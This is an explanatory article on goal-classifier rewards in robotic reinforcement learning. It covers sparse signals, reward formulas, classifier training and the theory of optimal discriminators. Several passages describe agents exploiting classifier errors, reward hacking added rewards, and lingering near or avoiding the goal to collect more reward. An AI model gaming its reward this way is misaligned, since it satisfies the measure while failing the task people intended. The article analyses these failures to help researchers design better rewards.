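# Goal-classifier rewards in reinforcement learning and why their signal is sparse

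## What a goal-classifier reward is and what is said against it

A goal classifier is a model that takes an observation, usually a camera image, and outputs the probability that it shows a finished task. Engineers who train robots by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward, can use that probability as the reward. They then only have to supply pictures of the result they want, such as a mug on its coaster, and don't have to program a measure of success or show the robot how to do the task.

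The usual objection to goal-classifier rewards is that recognising a goal does little to help a robot reach it. A robot that has never got a mug onto a coaster may receive the same low reward whatever it tries, so it may need far more attempts than a robot whose reward rises as the mug gets closer. Most of the evidence for and against comes from robot arms and simulated control tasks.

### Reinforcement learning with a mug and a coaster

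Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, trained a real robot arm to push a mug until it stood completely within a coaster. The program that controls the arm is the *agent*. Everything it acts on, including the table, the mug and even the arm's own motors, is the *environment*. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the positions of the mug, the coaster and the arm. Instead of these positions, the agent received an *observation*, a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, and had to extract what it needed from that. Researchers often treat the observation as the full state, a simplification that Murphy (2024) sets out at the start of *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field.

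An *action* here is a desired movement of the gripper. The agent picks actions using a *policy*, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. One action and the observation that follows it make up one *environment step*. The mug task ran for about 6,200 steps in about 90 minutes, or a little under a second per step. On a real robot, the number of steps determines the hours of machine time, and researchers use it to measure how much training a method needs.

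After each step the agent receives a *reward*, a single number r. Its aim is to collect a high total over time, even where that means a low reward on the next step. The name for this total is the *return*, and later rewards usually count for less in it. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025), a paper on learning from a handful of demonstrations, gives the standard form:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. Suppose γ is 0.99, and the arm receives a reward of 1 when the mug reaches the coaster and 0 at every other step. Success 10 steps from now contributes about 0.90 to the return, and success 50 steps from now contributes about 0.61.

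The *value function* V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it keeps following its policy. In the example just given, the reward is 0 whether the mug is 10 or 50 steps from the coaster, but the values of those states are 0.90 and 0.61, provided the policy reliably finishes the job. Value can therefore increase towards the goal even where the reward is constant. However, the agent has to estimate values from the rewards it has collected, and these are all 0 until its first success.

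### Sparse, dense and well-shaped rewards

A *sparse reward* is the same almost everywhere and differs only at or near success. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, write it as a function of the distance d(s, g) between the current state s and the goal g:

r(s, g) = 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

For the mug, d would be the distance from the mug to the centre of the coaster and δ the tolerance. Such a reward is easy to specify because it needs only a criterion for being finished. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, give two reasons why learning from it is harder. First, all failed attempts earn the same return, so the agent has no grounds for preferring one failure to another until it reaches the goal by chance. Second, once an attempt succeeds, the agent still has to work out which of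 its many actions deserve credit.

A *dense reward* varies from step to step before the agent reaches the goal. An obvious choice is the negative distance to the goal, −d(s, g), which rises as the mug approaches the coaster. A dense reward is *well-shaped* if following its increases leads to the goal, but many dense rewards are not well-shaped.

Trott and colleagues built a small example in which an agent has five steps to reach a goal on a warped circular track. Its reward depends on its straight-line distance from the goal at the end. In one direction from the start, that distance shrinks up to a certain point and then grows again, so the agent has to get further away before it can reach the goal. It learned to stop at that point. Similarly, in a two-dimensional maze, an agent with the distance reward learned to run into a corridor at the top and did not reach the goal in any of five training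 runs. A method that used the sparse reward and relabelled failed attempts as successes at reaching wherever they ended found the goal in only one of five runs, so the dense reward did slightly worse than the sparse one in this maze.

The distance reward has the right optimum because, as Trott and colleagues point out, any state that maximises it is also one in which the agent has reached the goal. The difficulty is in getting the agent to such a state.

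This also happens with real robots. Singh and colleagues trained a robot arm to drape a cloth over a box and, for comparison, tried a hand-written reward that measured how close the gripper was to its final position. The gripper moved there in a straight line and failed to drape the cloth, because no straight-line movement can do the task. The reward also left out the cloth, so the example combines two faults.

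A more recent and more tightly controlled experiment separates how often a reward is given from what it is given for. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, used a grid game in which the agent has to remember an invisible path and a wrong step resets its position. They kept the game and the learning algorithm fixed and changed only the reward. With a reward for success alone, five types of neural network with memory solved between 14% and 20% of games. Adding a reward for each bit of forward progress raised that to between 26% and 75%. A third version gave rewards about as often, but for stepping back onto squares the agent already knew. Success then fell to between 2% and 7%, lower than with the success-only reward, even though the added rewards were too small to change which policy was best.

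The rewards for progress were also much larger than those for irrelevant moves (0.1 against less than 0.001), so the difference in what was rewarded does not fully explain the gap between those two versions. This does not affect the comparison with the sparse reward, where adding even tiny rewards for irrelevant moves made performance worse. Irrelevant rewards did not always do harm. In a second game, where the agent must remember an object and use it to choose which way to turn, three of the five networks scored no better than chance with the sparse reward, and their scores were the same with irrelevant rewards added. Both games are small grids with rewards that the researchers wrote themselves. They show that a reward can be dense without being shaped toward the goal, but not how often this happens with rewards learned from images.

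Extra rewards can also lead to what Müller and Kudenko describe as *reward hacking*, where the agent maximises the added signal and neglects the task. One known protection is *potential-based shaping*. The designer chooses a function Φ(s) that estimates how good a state is and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This addition leaves the set of best policies unchanged whatever Φ is (in tasks of finite length, Φ must be zero in final states), but a poor Φ may speed up learning only a little.

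### Why people turn to goal observations

Both formulas above require measuring d(s, g), but a camera records only pixels, not the positions of the mug and the coaster. Robotics researchers have usually worked around this with special equipment. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) lists examples such as thermal cameras or scales to judge pouring, motion capture to follow a pancake, and an accelerometer on a door handle. Each new task needs its own setup, and a robot that depends on one cannot easily learn outside the laboratory. The alternative is to write a vision program that locates the mug, but learning directly from images was attractive because it would make such a program unnecessary.

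Demonstrations avoid the measuring problem. A person moves the arm by hand or steers it remotely, and the agent learns from the recording. Singh and colleagues object that this is laborious and unnatural for most people, and that it gives up too much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let the robot find out for itself how to do something. Xie and colleagues distinguish examples of *what* success looks like from examples of *how* to achieve it. A user may well have only the first kind. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019), a plain-language account of the robot work, gives everyday examples such as pouring a certain amount of wine, or folding clothes or setting a table in a certain way. Someone could show each of these goals in a photograph without knowing how a robot arm should move.

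Such a photograph is a *goal observation*, an image or state that shows the finished task but not the steps that led to it. Singh and colleagues supplied 80 of them for the mug task. Judging images is easier for a person than programming a reward, but a training run produces tens or hundreds of thousands of images. That is too many to judge by hand, so the classifier labels most of them.

One reason to train a classifier, rather than reward a robot for how closely the current image matches a single target image, is that a pixel-by-pixel comparison can reward the wrong behavior. *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem. The arm and its shadow fill much of the picture and the mug only a little, so the robot can get a good match by putting its arm where it appears in the target image and ignoring the mug.

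Better measures of similarity would help with that, but whatever the measure, a single image shows only one of the arrangements that meet the goal. In another task from Singh and colleagues, the arm holds a book, starting from a different place each time, and has to put it into any of several free slots on a shelf. A target image shows the book in one slot, so a robot that tries to match it will head for that slot even when another is closer. A classifier trained on pictures of the book in different slots can accept all of them, and the robot trained with it usually chose the nearest. Many household goals can also be met by more than one arrangement. In an example from Ebert and colleagues, a cup should stand in front of a plate, wherever the plate is, and the position of the arm doesn't matter.

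Xie and colleagues write a goal classifier as a function ŷ = f(o), where o is the observation and ŷ, between 0 and 1, is the predicted probability of success. It does not explicitly measure distance to the goal. Ebert and colleagues also tried a method that does, in which the user clicks on an object and on the place where it should go. The remaining distance gives the robot a smooth signal that favours movement in the right direction at every step, even if the destination is too far away to reach within the planned sequence of actions. A goal classifier is trained to distinguish finished from unfinished tasks, not to provide this signal, and it can make errors that an agent learns to exploit.

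### The objection of 2019

In *Perceptual Values from Observation*, Edwards and Isbell (2019) criticize the approach of training a classifier on "single-goal observations" and using it as the reward, citing papers by Xie and colleagues and by Singh and colleagues as examples. They write that "goal-prediction is essentially a sparse-reward problem and thus may not shape behavior". They conclude that the approach needs little demonstration data but may need more interaction with the environment than methods that provide more guidance. They expect a general trade-off between how much experience people give the agent and how long the agent takes to learn. They also write that rewards that track the distance to the goal are likely to be better shaped.

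This is a short remark in the related-work section of a paper on learning values from videos of experts. Edwards and Isbell do not test it. Their experiment compares their own method with ordinary reinforcement learning in a platform game and does not include a goal classifier. They also hedge almost every step, with "may" for the extra interaction and "likely" for the better shape, so it would be unfair to treat the passage as a finding. Still, it clearly states a common worry, and it contains three claims that could each be true or false independently.

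A goal classifier's signal may not be flat, because the classifier outputs a probability, which could in principle rise gradually as the mug nears the coaster. Whether it does may depend largely on how the classifier was trained and on the formula that converts its output into a reward, and the two papers that Edwards and Isbell cite use different formulas. The signal matters most for the observations an agent meets before its first success, since a reward that rises only near the goal doesn't help an agent that never gets close.

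A flat reward need not increase the number of environment steps if the agent soon reaches the goal by chance. Nearly random pushing will sometimes move a mug onto a coaster a few centimetres away, but it will rarely slide a book into a slot. The increase probably grows with the length of the task and depends on how the agent explores. Measuring it requires comparing step counts from experiments that change the reward but keep the learning algorithm the same.

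Denser guidance may not lower the number of steps needed for the same task, because a dense reward can point the wrong way, as it does in the maze and the grid game. A fair test would compare a goal classifier with a denser reward on one task, using the same robot or simulator, and would count the work needed to obtain the guidance. If the denser reward comes from demonstrations, the robot time saved has to be weighed against the work of recording them.

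## Training the classifier and turning its output into a reward

A *fixed classifier* is a goal classifier that engineers train once, before reinforcement learning starts, and then leave unchanged. Papers often call it the naive classifier. Singh and colleagues summarise the procedure as fitting the classifier to labelled examples, then running reinforcement learning with a reward computed from its output. The engineer mainly has to decide which examples to collect and which formula to use for the reward.

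### The procedure with a fixed classifier

Training requires two sets of observations. *Positives* show the finished task and *negatives* show anything else. Each observation oₙ has a label yₙ, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. The classifier f is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σₙ [ yₙ log f(oₙ) + (1 − yₙ) log(1 − f(oₙ)) ]

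The first term applies only to positive examples and the second only to negative ones. Confident mistakes add the most to the loss. With natural logarithms, an output of 0.5 for a positive example adds about 0.7, while an output of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) used this procedure to train a robot arm on four industrial tasks, such as pushing a memory module into its socket on a motherboard. For each task, an operator steered the arm remotely and pressed a button to mark success. The roughly 1,500 frames recorded while the button was down became the positives, and about 3,000 other frames became the negatives. The classifier uses an image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Johannsmeier and Narang left that network unchanged and trained only a small part on top of it, for 100 optimisation steps. They then froze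 the whole classifier. During reinforcement learning, the arm received a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's output was above 0.85, and 0 otherwise.

They took the recipe from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), who typically collected 200 positives and 1,000 negatives in about five minutes, and whose classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate on evaluation data. But if the evaluation data had the same mix of labels, a classifier that always answered "not finished" would be right 83% of the time. Small error rates also add up over an *episode*, one attempt from the starting position to the end. Johannsmeier and Narang allowed 150 to 200 steps per episode. If a classifier wrongly accepted 1% of unfinished observations, an arm that failed for 150 steps would still collect 1.5 rewards on average.

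Even so, a fixed classifier can be good enough. The robots that Luo and colleagues trained with one reached a success rate of 100% on every task, mostly within two and a half hours. However, each robot started with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and on most tasks a person also corrected it during training, so the classifier only had to confirm success, not guide the arm to it. Singh and colleagues tried a fixed classifier without demonstrations or corrections on their three real-robot tasks, and the robot failed all ten trials on each. The two projects also used different image networks, negatives and reward formulas, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered most.

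### Which examples to collect

The number of positive examples varies widely. In simulation, Singh and colleagues started with 10 per task. *HACTS* (2025), a paper on remote control of robots, used 200 for closing a trash bin. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) used 500 for a simulated four-legged robot whose joint angles and position were given as numbers, 1,000 for a maze seen from above, and 10,000 for an arm that learns from images to push a cylinder.

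These counts are hard to compare because 200 frames from a few recordings may show only a few different arrangements. Variety, such as the different slots in the bookshelf task, probably matters more than the total count.

Researchers can also obtain positives without finishing the task. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-Trained Text-to-Image Models Generate Visual Goals for Reinforcement Learning?*, used an image generator to edit pictures of the unfinished task, for example by removing a stain from a table. They made 1,024 edited pictures per task. In simulation, an agent trained with them turned on a light in 75% of trials, against 93% with real goal images, though results varied widely between runs. On a pushing task the figures were 28% and 30%. Pictures from a weaker editing method gave 0% and 3% on the two tasks, so the quality of the edits matters a great deal. The generator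 also sometimes produced impossible goals. When prompted for a robot arm picking up a bottle, it stretched the arm instead of bending its joints. Gao and colleagues kept retraining their classifier on new negatives from the agent, so their results do not show how well edited positives would work with a fixed classifier.

Negatives are harder to choose, because there are many more ways for a task to be unfinished than finished. The easiest source is random behaviour, and Fu and colleagues trained their fixed classifier on equal numbers of positives and observations from a randomly acting agent. Such an agent rarely moves a mug far, so a classifier could separate the two sets by whether the mug has left its starting area. It might then give a high score to a mug on the wrong side of the table, and nothing in the training data would correct this. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the fixed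 classifier worked reasonably well in the maze but failed on the four-legged robot and the pushing task.

Negatives can also come from video of people doing the task, and *Learning Multimodal Contact-Rich Skills from Demonstrations Without Reward Engineering* (2021) gets many of its negatives this way. The video frames cover the route to the goal but show few of the mistakes a beginner makes.

A person can also stage failures. Johannsmeier and Narang included failures in which memory modules were only partly inserted, seated unevenly or touching the wrong slot. They consider these near misses important for avoiding false positives. Luo and colleagues collected extra examples where they found a classifier made errors. Both approaches depend on someone noticing or predicting the failure, and an agent that practises for hours may find one that nobody thought of.

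Singh and colleagues argue that a fixed classifier is safe from exploitation only if the negatives cover the entire state space. That is impractical for camera images, so they and others add the agent's own failures to the negatives during training.

### Few-shot goal inference

Collecting hundreds of examples for every new task is burdensome when a robot must learn many tasks. Xie and colleagues wanted a classifier that could learn a new goal from five positive examples and no negative ones. Ordinary training cannot do this, because a classifier that labels every input "finished" fits the five examples perfectly.

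Their solution was to train on many earlier tasks first, in a way that prepares the network for learning the next one. This is called *meta-training*. Each earlier task i has both positives and negatives. The procedure starts from shared network weights θ and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a task and draw a few of its positives, Dᵢ⁺.
2. Take one gradient step on those positives alone, which gives weights adapted to the task: θᵢ′ = θ − α∇L(θ; Dᵢ⁺), where α is the step size.
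3. Measure the loss of the adapted classifier on other examples from the same task, both positive and negative.
4. Change the shared weights θ so that this loss becomes smaller.

The negatives in step 3 prevent the classifier from accepting everything. If it did so after the gradient step on five positives, the loss on the negatives would be high, and step 4 would adjust θ to avoid this. Over many tasks, the network can also learn what to ignore, such as the position of the arm in tasks about arranging objects. For a new task, the user supplies five positives, and one gradient step on them produces the classifier.

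Each new task needs less data, but someone still has to provide data for the training tasks. For arranging objects with a real robot arm, Xie and colleagues used 122 training tasks, each with about 25 positives and 45 negatives. For simulated rope shaping, they used 360 training tasks with 30 positives each. They used the positives from other tasks as negatives and added 1,000 shared negatives from random actions.

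They first used the predicted probability as the reward. This worked reasonably well, but the network was sometimes confident when it was wrong. They therefore set the reward to 0 when the probability was below a threshold and otherwise kept the probability as the reward, choosing the threshold on separate validation tasks. This removes many false positives, but also any guidance that low probabilities might have given.

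Xie and colleagues compared this reward with two others that measured similarity to the five goal images. One used pixels, and the other used compressed descriptions of the images from an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to summarise an image and reconstruct it. On 30 new rope shapes, the median distance from the target shape was 0.27 with the classifier, 0.54 with pixels and 0.59 with the autoencoder. It was 0.16 with a reward computed from the rope's true position, which a real robot would not have. In a simulated 3D room, the agent had to walk up to a particular object. It succeeded in 77.8% of 45 trials with the classifier, 33% with pixels and 44% with the autoencoder.

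The classifier's reward is 0 below its threshold, so it is sparser than the dense rewards from the two similarity measures, but it did better here. Its main weakness is that the agent can get a high reward for states that the classifier wrongly accepts, which happened in most of the rope tasks that went badly. On the real robot, the most common cause of failure was unfamiliar extra objects in the scene. The navigation test was easier in this respect because it used new combinations of objects that had already appeared in the classifier's training data.

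### Five ways to compute the reward

Researchers have used at least five simple formulas to turn the classifier's output, p, into a reward. The table gives the reward from each formula at four values of p, using natural logarithms and a threshold of 0.85.

| Reward | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if p > 0.85, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| p | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
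| log p | −9.21 | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.01 |
| log p − log(1 − p), the log-odds | −9.21 | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 |
| −log(1 − p) | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 |

Suppose a mug is far from the coaster and a push raises p from 0.0001 to 0.01. If the reward is p or −log(1 − p), it rises by about 0.01, which would hardly affect what the agent learns. Log p and the log-odds both rise by about 4.6, so they separate states with low p from one another much more clearly.

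Near the goal, a rise in the classifier's probability p from 0.5 to 0.99 adds about 0.5 to the reward p and 0.7 to log p, but 3.9 to −log(1 − p) and 4.6 to the log-odds. The reward −log(1 − p) mainly separates states with high p, while the log-odds separate states at both high and low p. The 0/1 reward separates only states on opposite sides of the threshold.

A reward formula can only enlarge differences already in p. If the classifier outputs 0.0001 for every unfinished observation, log p is −9.21 for all of them, as flat as the 0/1 reward. If p varies for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a shadow, log p enlarges that variation too. The advantage of log p therefore depends on whether small probabilities reflect progress. Singh and colleagues write that log-probabilities often rise smoothly as the agent approaches the goal, and they use log p for this reason among others. *SERL* (2024),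 a software package for training real robots, also uses log p.

Edwards and Isbell cite two papers in their objection. Xie and colleagues use a reward with a threshold, which makes it sparse by design. Singh and colleagues use log p, which may or may not be sparse in practice.

### Reward as the probability of an event

There is also a theoretical reason for using log p. Fu and colleagues replace the reward with an event e, which either happens or does not happen at each step. For the mug task, the event is that the mug is on the coaster, and the classifier estimates its probability. Suppose the aim is for the event to happen at *every step*. If the probabilities along the agent's path are p₁, p₂, …, p_T, the chance of this is their product. Its logarithm is

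log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T

This is the undiscounted return of an agent rewarded with log p at each step, so an engineer who chooses log p as the reward also chooses this aim, perhaps unintentionally.

The aim suits tasks such as balancing, where the agent should stay in a good state throughout. A mug that starts away from the coaster cannot be on it at every step, and usually it is enough to get it there once. The chance that the event happens *at least once* is

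1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T)

Maximizing the chance of success at every step can favour different behaviour from maximizing the chance of success at least once. Suppose one path has success probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 over three steps, and another has 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The first path is better for succeeding at every step, with a probability of 0.125 compared with 0.009. The second is better for succeeding at least once, with a probability of 0.919 compared with 0.875, because its last step is much closer to certain success.

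To learn from single steps, the agent needs a rule that links the value of one state to the value of the next. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. Here it is the logarithm of the probability that the aim is met from that step on. V(s′) is the corresponding value of the next state s′, and E is the average over possible next states. The update rules are:

Every step: Q(s, a) = log p(e=1|s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

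At least once: Q(s, a) = log( p(e=1|s, a) + p(e=0|s, a) · E[exp V(s′)] )

In the first rule, the event has to happen now and at every later step, so the two logarithms are added. If the next state is certain, this rule reduces to the reward now plus the value of the next state. In the second rule, the event either happens now, or doesn't happen now but may still happen later. If p is always 0 or 1, the second rule leads to the same policy as a sparse reward of 1 at the goal, with the episode ending there.

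Fu and colleagues compared the two aims, succeeding once and succeeding at every step, in a simulated task where an arm throws a block at a target. They calculated the event's probability from the block's distance to the target, without a classifier. On average, the block came within 0.25 of the target when the aim was to succeed once and within 0.36 when it was to succeed at every step. The difference is in the expected direction, but each method had only five runs and the spread was about 0.2. When they instead learned the probabilities from goal observations, the two aims led to nearly the same final distance in five of six comparisons. The choice of aim seems to have mattered less than the quality of the classifier.

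The at-least-once formula can overestimate success when used with a learned classifier, because it treats each step as a new chance of success. If a mug sits beside the coaster for 100 steps and the classifier gives each image a success probability of 0.05, the formula puts the chance of at least one success at 99.4%, even though all 100 images show the same unfinished scene.

### Lingering near the goal and ending early

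The sign of the reward also matters when the agent's behaviour determines how long an episode lasts. Suppose the reward is p and the episode ends once the mug is on the coaster. Finishing immediately earns 0.99. Leaving the mug at the edge of the coaster, where p is 0.5, earns about 32 over the next 100 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, so the agent does better by never finishing. If the reward is −log(1 − p) instead, finishing earns 4.61, but waiting at the edge for seven steps earns more.

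With log p the problem is reversed, because the reward at every step is negative. Suppose the episode also ends if the mug falls off the table. Pushing the mug carefully to the coaster might take 20 steps at −4.61 each, for a discounted total of about −84, while knocking it off the table in one step might give about −9. An agent that has not yet found a quick way to the coaster would therefore get a higher return by knocking the mug off.

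*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) described both problems in imitation learning. Its classifier is a *discriminator*, retrained throughout learning to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's. The argument also applies to goal classifiers, because it depends only on the sign of the reward and on what ends an episode.

Even with a perfect discriminator, an agent can get more reward by avoiding the goal than by reaching it. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider one that gives a reward of R for each action the expert would take and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal can finish and receive R. It can also put off finishing forever by alternating between a wrong action and a right one, for a discounted return of γR + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²). This is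 more than R whenever γ is above about 0.62, and about 50 times R when γ = 0.99.

Jena and colleagues then tested the formulas in five small grid worlds. With −log(1 − p), the agent's success rate was 3% in one world and 0% in the other four. With log p, it was 100% in the two worlds where only success ends the episode, and 83% to 93% in the three that have other endings, such as stepping into lava. The log-odds can be positive or negative, so they can penalise loops without penalising every step. With them, the success rate was 100% in the same two worlds and 91% to 97% in the other three.

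In the control experiment most useful for judging log p, the agent received the same negative reward at every step. This reward gave it no information about the goal, yet it succeeded in every trial in an empty room, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. Log p is also negative, so when an agent succeeds with it, the penalty at each step may explain some of the success that seems to come from the classifier.

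But the log-odds are not always the best choice. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that a discriminator easily recognises an untrained agent, so the log-odds are mostly negative at first and the agent may learn to end episodes early. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight formulas on six simulated control tasks, most of them about walking or running. Both p and −log(1 − p) matched or came close to the expert's performance on all six. The log-odds scored about zero on three tasks, and log p on four. In several of these tasks a fall ends the episode, so it helps to reward the agent for staying in it, whereas in the grid worlds the agent has to finish.

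An engineer can avoid much of this by choosing when episodes end. If every episode has the same length, the agent cannot gain by prolonging it or cutting it short, and adding a constant to the reward does not change which policy is best. The agent then has to keep the mug on the coaster until time runs out. Alternatively, the engineer can use the 0/1 reward and end the episode as soon as p crosses the threshold. Waiting beside the coaster then earns nothing, and discounting favours an early success. *Learning Multimodal Contact-Rich Skills from Demonstrations Without Reward Engineering* uses a compromise, with a reward of p − 1 below the threshold and 1 above it. The reward below the threshold still rises with p, and because it is negative, it discourages waiting, but it may again give the agent a reason to end an episode early.

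## Why the signal is flat or misleading away from the goal

The loss that trains a goal classifier contains no term for distance to the goal. Every observation of an unfinished task has the label 0, whether the mug is one push from the coaster or at the far end of the table. The best possible classifier under this loss outputs 0 for all of them. Real classifiers are imperfect, and any guidance they give an agent before its first success comes from their errors.

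### The best possible classifier

Let g(s) be the density of goal observations at s, which is roughly how often s turns up among the positives, and let q(s) be the same for the negatives. If there are equal numbers of both, the loss at s is proportional to

−g(s) log D(s) − q(s) log(1 − D(s))

where D(s) is the classifier's output. A flexible enough classifier can choose D(s) separately for every s. The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which gives g(s)/D(s) = q(s)/(1 − D(s)), and therefore

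D(s) = g(s) / (g(s) + q(s))

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues derived this formula in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) for classifiers used to generate images. If an observation is three times as common among the positives as among the negatives, the best output is 0.75. Luo and colleagues use five negatives for every positive, which multiplies q(s) by five and lowers the best output to 0.375.

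If an observation occurs among the negatives but never among the positives, g(s) is 0, and so is D(s). A mug 1 centimetre off the coaster and a mug 40 centimetres off both get 0, so the classifier does not rank one above the other. If an observation occurs in neither set, the formula gives 0/0. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on image generation points out that training never visits such points and that the classifier's behaviour there is undefined. With a fixed classifier, these observations may make up much of what the agent encounters.

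The loss even penalises a classifier for giving partial credit. Outputs of 0.3 for a mug near the coaster and 0.01 for a distant one would make a better reward than 0 for both, but the 0.3 would add 0.36 to the loss for the nearby mug. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, uses a network with two outputs for this reason or a similar one. The target for the success output is 0 on every frame of a demonstration except the last, where it is 1. The target for the progress output rises throughout the demonstration. Training on the success targets alone would not push the network to score a half-finished task above one that has just begun.

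The best output can be above 0 before the goal is reached, because an unfinished task can look finished. Suppose a robot has to put a cup in a drawer and close it. The closed drawer looks the same with or without the cup inside, so if that picture is equally common in both sets, the best output is 0.5, and the robot receives 0.5 for doing nothing. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2026) describes this as a general limit of judging a task from a single observation, since similar-looking states can mean different things depending on what happened earlier.

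### Perfect discriminators in image generation

The same problem is well known in *generative adversarial networks*, where a generator network produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The generator improves by following the discriminator's gradient, which measures how its output would change if the image changed slightly. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves two theorems about when this gradient disappears.

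The first theorem assumes that real and generated images occupy two separate regions, each closed and bounded. An optimal discriminator then exists that outputs 1 on all real images and 0 on all generated ones, and its gradient is zero on both.

The second theorem applies even if the two regions meet, but it adds other conditions. Each set of images must lie on a closed *manifold*, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. The two surfaces must not "perfectly align", which roughly means that they cross wherever they meet instead of running along each other. Each distribution must also be spread continuously over its surface. Under these conditions, a perfect discriminator exists, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere on both surfaces.

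Arjovsky and Bottou tested this by training a generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, freezing it, and training a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy quickly even with the best generator, whose images looked very good, and sometimes did so in fewer than 50 iterations. The gradient available to the generator shrank as the discriminator improved, in one case by five orders of magnitude over 4,000 iterations. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) generalises the theorems and traces the constant output more directly to the use of a finite sample. A flexible enough network can perfectly separate any finite sets of positives and negatives that have no image in common.

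These results do not carry over to goal classifiers unchanged. A reinforcement learning agent usually doesn't follow the classifier's gradient. It only compares the rewards of observations it has reached, so the harm comes from the classifier's constant output. Finished and unfinished pictures of one scene can also shade into each other, for example as a mug overhangs a coaster by less and less. The two sets then share an edge, but the first theorem requires a gap between them and the second excludes sets that share an edge. The formula for D(s) needs neither condition, and it still gives 0 on one side of the edge and 1 on the other.

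A more important limit is that the theorems prove a perfect discriminator exists but don't show that training will find it. Johannsmeier and Narang trained only a small part of their classifier, for 100 steps, so it may be far from perfect.

### A straight corridor

A small example shows what an imperfect classifier can add. An agent walks along a corridor with positions 0 to 10, one position per step, and the goal is at 10. A perfect classifier would output 0 at positions 0 to 9 and 1 at position 10. Suppose the engineer uses a *logistic classifier* instead, which puts a straight-line function of the position through an S-shaped curve:

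p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(s − 9.5)))

| Position | p | log p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000006 | −19.0 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | −9.0 |
| 8 | 0.05 | −3.0 |
| 9 | 0.27 | −1.3 |
| 10 | 0.73 | −0.3 |

If the reward is p, walking from 0 to 5 raises it by about 0.0001, while the last step raises it by 0.46. Small errors in the agent's value estimates would easily hide the first increase, so the reward is flat in practice for most of the corridor. If the reward is log p, each step adds about 2 until the last two, which add 1.7 and 1.0. An agent that has never been past position 5 could then still learn that 5 is better than 4.

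The training data contain no information about distance to the goal, because positions 0 to 9 all have the same label. Log p appears to track that distance because the form of the model gives it a slope. A straight line that separates position 9 from position 10 has to keep falling back to position 0, so the reward at position 2 is an extrapolation from a boundary at 9.5.

The data do not determine how steep the slope is either. Replacing the 2 in the formula with 10 lowers the total loss over the eleven positions from 0.68 to 0.01, and larger numbers lower it further. Longer training would therefore make p flatter and log p steeper. The slope points the right way only because a position's number increases by one with every step towards the goal.

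The boundary can also end up in the wrong place. If the negatives come from a random agent that never got past position 3, a boundary at 6.5 separates the two sets just as well. The classifier then outputs 0.95 at position 8, and an agent that stops there loses almost no reward.

### What a neural network does instead

A neural network can fit curves as well as straight lines, so its output away from the goal is harder to predict. One reason is that the loss barely constrains small probabilities. For a negative example, outputs of 0.0001 and 0.000001 differ by only 0.0001 in the loss, but by 4.6 in log p. Training therefore has almost no effect on which of the two the network outputs. The output may depend on the mug's position, or on lighting and shadows, in which case the reward is jagged.

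Arjovsky and Bottou found a similar problem when a generator learns from log D. Goodfellow and colleagues had recommended this objective because it gives stronger gradients early on, when the discriminator confidently rejects the generator's samples. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if the discriminator's errors behave like independent random noise, the updates have infinite variance. They acknowledge that this assumption is too strong, but in their experiments the gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, and the updates made the images worse.

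Further from the training data, the signal seems to depend on the type of input. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied simple ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Just outside the range of the training data, the networks' output became almost exactly linear along any direction away from the origin. They proved this for very wide two-layer networks trained with a squared loss, and saw it in experiments with other depths and widths. The slope depends on the direction and the training data, and it reliably matched the true function only if that function was linear and the data covered all directions. If a goal classifier's log-odds behave the same way, log p will often have a slope where there are no data, but nothing ensures that following it leads to the goal.

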